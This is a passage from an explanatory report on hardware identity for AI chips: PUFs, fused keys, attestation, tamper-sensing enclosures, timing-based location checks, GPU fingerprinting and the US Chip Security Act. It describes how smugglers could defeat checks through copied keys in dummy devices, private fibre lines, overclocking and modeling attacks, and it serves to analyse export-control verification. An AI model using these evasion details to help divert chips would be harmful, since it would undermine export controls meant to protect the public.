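A registry that uses fused numbers relies on the factory to give every chip a different number and record them all. A fused key adds a risk if equipment at the test site generates the key and writes it into the chip, because the site could keep a copy and impersonate the chip for the rest of its life. A chip that generates its own key and burns it into its own fuses avoids this risk. So does a PUF, as long as the enrolment firmware does not leak the response.

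In all these cases, someone has to vouch that the recorded public key came from a real chip. A corrupt operator could enrol a key that exists only in software. The registry would then contain a valid identity that belongs to no chip, and the real chip would leave the factory unrecorded.

A PUF also creates a new problem, because its key depends on the helper data from enrolment. If the holder deletes that data, the chip cannot prove its identity. The registry can keep a spare copy, because helper data is not secret. But if the firmware allows a second enrolment, the holder can give the chip a new key and break the link with its old registry entry. The designer could prevent this by making the chip reject helper data without the manufacturer's signature, or by blowing a fuse after the first enrolment, so a dependable PUF identity may need a fuse as well.

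Trust is harder to establish between rival governments. Cankaya argues that a record at TSMC would spare the United States and China from relying on each other's chip counts. A PUF would undo part of that advantage, because the enrolment circuit and firmware come from the chip's designer, which is often an American company. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for any verification built into AI chips, and say that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

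### Attestation with a PUF-derived key

An inspector may also want to know what software the chip is running. Attestation provides this information in a signed statement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the usual design, which needs a key pair unique to the device. A security module holds the private key, and the verifier receives the public key in advance. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, collects measurements such as which firmware the device has loaded, and the security module signs them.

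With an SRAM PUF, the process would go as follows:

1. At power-up, the first boot code recovers the root secret from the PUF and its helper data.
2. It hashes the next piece of firmware and combines the hash with the root secret to produce the attestation key.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the firmware hash.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the registry and the hash against a list of approved firmware.

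Only the first step involves the PUF. With a fused secret, the chip would read its fuses instead.

The second step is optional, but it protects against a known attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes attackers who replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage as the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the check wrongly passes, the chip runs unauthorised code. When the key depends on the firmware's hash, that code gets a different key, so its signatures will not match the key in the registry. However, every legitimate update also changes the key, so the manufacturer has to certify the new one.

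Reuel and colleagues still list as an open question whether trusted execution environments can robustly attest to the identity of a specific chip. A PUF would make the storage of the chip's secret more secure, but it would not show that the measurements are accurate or that the isolation works.

### A PUF in the wall of an enclosure

Petrie and Aarne would use a PUF for a different purpose, tamper protection, which a fused key could not provide alone. In the devices they describe, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a small processor monitors an AI chip and certifies that its work has followed agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both. The PUF would be part of the enclosure. In their example, a conductive mesh runs through the enclosure wall, and the processor derives a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling or cutting the wall changes those properties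 and the key is lost, so the device can no longer sign certificates or decrypt its protected data.

The enclosure addresses a weakness of PUFs inside chips, where an attacker can remove most of the silicon without changing the PUF's response. It also needs no battery, whereas conventional tamper sensors must stay powered to detect an attack while the machine is off.

Petrie and Aarne see two main limits. First, generating the key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure may also need active sensors. Second, losing the key does not stop the AI chip from computing. To disable the chip, the designer would have to encrypt something it cannot run without, such as its firmware or tuning settings. A capable attacker who obtained that firmware once could unlock every stolen device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

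The wall must also detect damage without false alarms from heat or ageing. Like other PUFs, it needs error correction to tolerate small natural changes, but that correction may also mask a small hole. An AI accelerator gives off a lot of heat, which makes it harder to enclose than the security processors that already have such protection. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest US government rating for physical protection.

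For a registry, this PUF would identify the enclosure and only indirectly the chip inside. A technician who opened the enclosure for a legitimate repair would destroy that identity too, and someone would have to enrol the device again. The enclosure could surround one chip or a whole rack, in which case a single repair could affect many chips.

### What chips carry now, and how long a change would take

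The H100 already has much of what a registry would need: fused keys, a boot process that accepts only signed firmware, and remote attestation. It is weakest against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential-computing system could withstand sophisticated tampering. Ansari considers attestation on existing commercial hardware a near-term option, but expects that making it resist a state with physical access will require research and development.

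PUFs have reached data centres in other kinds of chip. Data Center Knowledge's *Security Tech Based on Each Chip's Unique 'Fingerprint' Comes to Data Centers* (2021) reports that the start-up Fungible used an SRAM PUF from Intrinsic ID in a processor for server system management. Fungible's firmware checked the fingerprint to confirm that it was running on the right machine, which guards against hardware swaps in transit. Intrinsic ID's chief executive said at the time that the technology was in about 250 million devices and 80 chip families, from companies including NXP, Xilinx and Intel. Those are a vendor's figures, but they suggest that large-scale production is not the obstacle.

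The delay would come from redesigning AI chips and waiting for the old ones to lose their value. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security for its proposal. Ansari, drawing on the same report, adds 4 years for wide enough deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

Using a different method, Petrie and Aarne estimate that the change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow 1 to 4 years to add new hardware to all the leading chip designs and, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if computing power grew more slowly, because older chips would remain a larger share of the total.

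Both estimates are for whole security systems, and a PUF alone could be quicker. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) notes that PUFs based on circuits already in the chip, such as SRAM, need very little extra hardware. Intrinsic ID's version works through software and requires no change to manufacturing. If the boot firmware of an existing AI chip can read some memory before anything writes to it, the designer might be able to add a PUF through an update. But enrolment would then happen in the customer's data centre, possibly years after the sale, so the PUF could show only that the chip has stayed the same since enrolment.

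## Detecting smuggled chips: location checks, GPU fingerprints and the Chip Security Act

A chip's signature shows which chip replied, but not where it is. If a server at a known location also times the reply, it can calculate the chip's maximum possible distance, because no signal travels faster than light. Such checks are one option in the Chip Security Act, a US bill that congressional leaders agreed in late 2026 to add to the annual defence bill.

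### Timing a reply

Brass and Aarne described the method in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A trusted server, called a landmark, times the chip's signed reply to a fresh random number. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the one-way trip takes T milliseconds, the chip is at most D kilometres away, where

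D = 200 × T

For example, a round trip of 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Measurements from several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply proves little, because internet traffic takes detours and the chip's holder can add delay on purpose. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, roughly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far. By the formula, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km, which is farther than any two places on Earth are from each other. A regulator therefore needs landmarks close to the data centre and a strict deadline for replies. If a chip misses the deadline, the regulator can't rule out that it is in a restricted country.

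GPS is far more precise, but researchers have built a device that fakes its signals for about $200. Delay checks are harder to fool, but a private fibre line can do it. The line avoids the usual detours, so a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet delays will think the chip is closer than it is. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The verifier could instead assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no equipment can beat. But then correctly located chips might fail the check more than half the time. An attacker who takes over a third of the landmarks can also shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km.

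Brass and Aarne still recommend the method for catching smugglers. They expect a software-only version to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### When another device answers

Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, about 4,300 km away, and leaves a dummy in the rack. If the dummy has to forward each random number to the real chip, the extra distance adds at least 43 ms to the reply, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur will detect the delay. But if the smuggler has copied the chip's key, the dummy can sign the number itself and reply on time, and the real chip never has to go online again.

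In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that current location checks rely on keys in Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which is weak against physical attack. They set out to fix this weakness. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, cite work that broke that system at low cost.

The same check would work unchanged with a PUF-derived key. Such a key would be harder to copy than a fused one, but a copy of either would work equally well in the dummy.

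### A fingerprint instead of a key

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Tee and Happel's program identifies a GPU without a key, using small differences in how quickly its parts work. A GPU contains many blocks of cores. In each round, one thread from each block races to read a shared counter and add one to it, so the number a thread reads shows its place in the finishing order. This order varies from one GPU to another, and the program joins the results of many rounds into one long fingerprint.

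If the fingerprint were always the same, a smuggler could record it once and replay it. The verifier therefore sends a random seed that determines which threads race and how long each waits before starting. This makes the GPU a kind of strong PUF, with the seed as the challenge and the fingerprint as the response. As with other strong PUFs, the verifier has to collect a secret table of responses before the chip is sold. The program is ordinary software, so it needs no change to the chip.

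Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s, a data-centre AI chip, rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs for enrolment and the other two as later checks. They compared each check with all the enrolled fingerprints for the same seed by adding up the differences. The closest fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used two runs per check and took the better match, the figure rose to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

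That is a good result for unmodified commercial chips, but 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 were too similar to tell apart, the test would probably have included none of them, yet 100,000 GPUs would contain about half a million such pairs. The test also always picked the closest of the 24 enrolled GPUs, whereas a regulator has to accept or reject a device presented as a particular chip, and that device may not be enrolled.

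Enrolment could be slow too, because each check needs a new seed. With eight enrolment runs per seed, as in the test, a chip would need about 1.7 hours of enrolment for five years of weekly checks, or nearly 12 hours for daily checks.

Nobody yet knows how stable the fingerprints are. Tee and Happel say researchers still need to test them after transport and power cycles, across a range of temperatures, and over a GPU's lifetime.

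Security is the hardest of the open questions. A smuggler who owns the GPU can run the program about 11 million times a year, on any seeds, and train a model on the results to imitate the chip. Such models defeated most earlier strong PUFs. The GPU fingerprint may be harder to model, but Tee and Happel say that showing this would take repeated rounds of attack and redesign, ideally with inside knowledge of how the GPU works. They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a smuggler who had defeated the known ones would still fear an unfamiliar one. Each program would have to run on every chip before sale to give the verifier answers to compare against.

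### How 2.9 seconds can hide a continent

The fingerprint also takes a long time to compute, which weakens the location check. The landmark measures the travel time and the computing time together, so if the computing time varies by 1%, the verifier has to allow for 29 ms of uncertainty. In that time a signal covers 5,800 km of fibre, or 2,900 km each way. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so the check could miss a chip moved from one city to the other.

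The 1% figure is only an illustration, since Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varies. To locate a chip to within 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%. Even if the running time were perfectly steady, the check could fail if the smuggler sped up the program, for instance by overclocking the GPU. Finishing in 5% less time would save 145 ms, enough to hide a move of 14,500 km.

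A GPU has to prove its identity and its distance at once. If these were separate checks, with a quick signed reply to measure the distance and a slow fingerprint to confirm the identity, a dummy with a copied key could sign the quick reply itself and forward the seed to the real GPU, whose answer would not have to be fast. A much shorter program would help, if it could still tell GPUs apart. A dedicated strong PUF circuit would answer in far less time, but it would require new hardware and would face the same modeling attacks.

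### A fingerprint from memory delays

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes another software fingerprint, meant to help customers who rent a GPU check that the provider hasn't swapped it. The program measures how long each block of cores takes to reach different regions of memory. On one GPU under full load for six hours, the resulting map hardly changed, typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles.

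Alpay and Alpay report 100% accuracy in telling apart "distinct Blackwell dies" (Blackwell is a recent generation of Nvidia chips). However, they compared only two GPUs, and these were different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 blocks of cores and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. A verifier could tell those apart by counting the blocks. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their result does not show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model, and they rely on earlier studies to support that claim. Export control needs a method that can do this, because a smuggler would most likely have many chips of the same model.

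Alpay and Alpay's location results are stronger. Using 168 internet measurement points around the world, they located a rented B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, to within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out 11 false locations. But the measurement points timed responses from a network port on the host machine, not the GPU's calculation of its fingerprint, so the GPU could have been elsewhere. They say the method is suitable for cooperative hosts and is not tamper-proof.

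### Which smuggling routes a check could catch

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied how well location checks would work against smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, and cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, these chips have as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise says the undetected share could be 50% or 90%, and the total would be five times as large at 90% as at 50%.

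Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of these companies can divert them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

A location check with a secure identity would catch some routes and miss others:

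| Route | What the check would show | What a PUF would add |
|---|---|---|
| The holder moves the chip and keeps it online | Late replies | Nothing |
| A dummy forwards questions to the moved chip | Late replies | Nothing |
| A dummy signs with a copied key | Nothing unusual | A key that is harder to copy |
| The holder moves the chip and keeps it offline | A missing chip, but not its location | Nothing |
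| A Chinese company rents the chip over the internet | Nothing unusual, because the chip hasn't moved | Nothing |
| A shell company keeps the chip in a permitted country | Nothing unusual until the chip moves | Nothing |

A PUF would therefore matter for only one of these routes, and none of the smuggling cases described so far involved a copied key. Smugglers have had no reason to copy keys because shell companies and relabelled boxes have been enough. Mandatory location checks would give them a reason, and the keys in chips already sold would be the easiest to copy.

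Renting computing power needs a different kind of control. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026 requiring overseas data centres to get a US licence before supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. To enforce it, officials need to know who the customers are. Monfared and colleagues study how to tell from timed calculations whether a GPU is busy, but this does not identify the chip or its user.

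CSET compared five ways to check where chips are and found that only physical inspections and timed replies were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed replies and recommends inspections to follow up on the leads from them. An inspector could also find the dummy by opening the rack, which is impossible for a remote server.

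### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would have required exporters to equip high-performance AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" before shipping them. These could include regular location checks through a server or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

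The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. As quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the text defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Its first example is periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is allowed to keep the chips. Rehman reads the bill as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four options, including audits, any one of which is enough.

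The definition therefore doesn't require a PUF or any other unique identity inside the chip, since an audit alone could satisfy it, and an auditor could work from printed serial numbers. A PUF would be allowed as a hardware mechanism, but the timetable makes it unlikely. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to one year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Redesigning all the leading AI chips would take longer than that, so the first timed checks would almost certainly use the keys that chips already have.

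In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed, approved them on 3 December. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders could release the final text within days. As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law, and its wording could still change.

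### The arguments over tracking

Supporters want to see what happens to chips after export. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, says every chip that leaves the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Their case became easier to make on 3 December, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smuggling was taking place. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

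The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, disputes this and says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

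Nvidia's own product is better evidence that chips can be tracked at scale. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for proving the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the new policy is a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool judges location partly from communication delays. Its use at this scale does not show that the tracking would work against a smuggler who opens chips and copies keys.

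Another objection is that a chip's location reveals too little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is true, and a chip identity wouldn't show who the user is either. But a regulator that finds a chip in the wrong country can act without knowing who is using it.

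Privacy is a smaller concern if the checks stay coarse. Brass and Aarne acknowledge that precise locations could be sensitive, but their method only lets owners prove roughly where their chips are, and they say that knowing the country is often enough. Owners would have less choice about proving location once the law required it. GPU fingerprinting carries a separate privacy risk. Tee and Happel adapted their program from research on how websites could use the same differences between GPUs to track people.

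China objects to the whole package, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* in July, when lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the defence bill. Brass and Aarne argue that location checks could help trade, because a government that can verify where chips are has less need to restrict sales to entire countries. Buyers in places such as Malaysia might benefit, but the package would also bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

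Some critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also thinks the deadlines are far too long and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them after May 2025.
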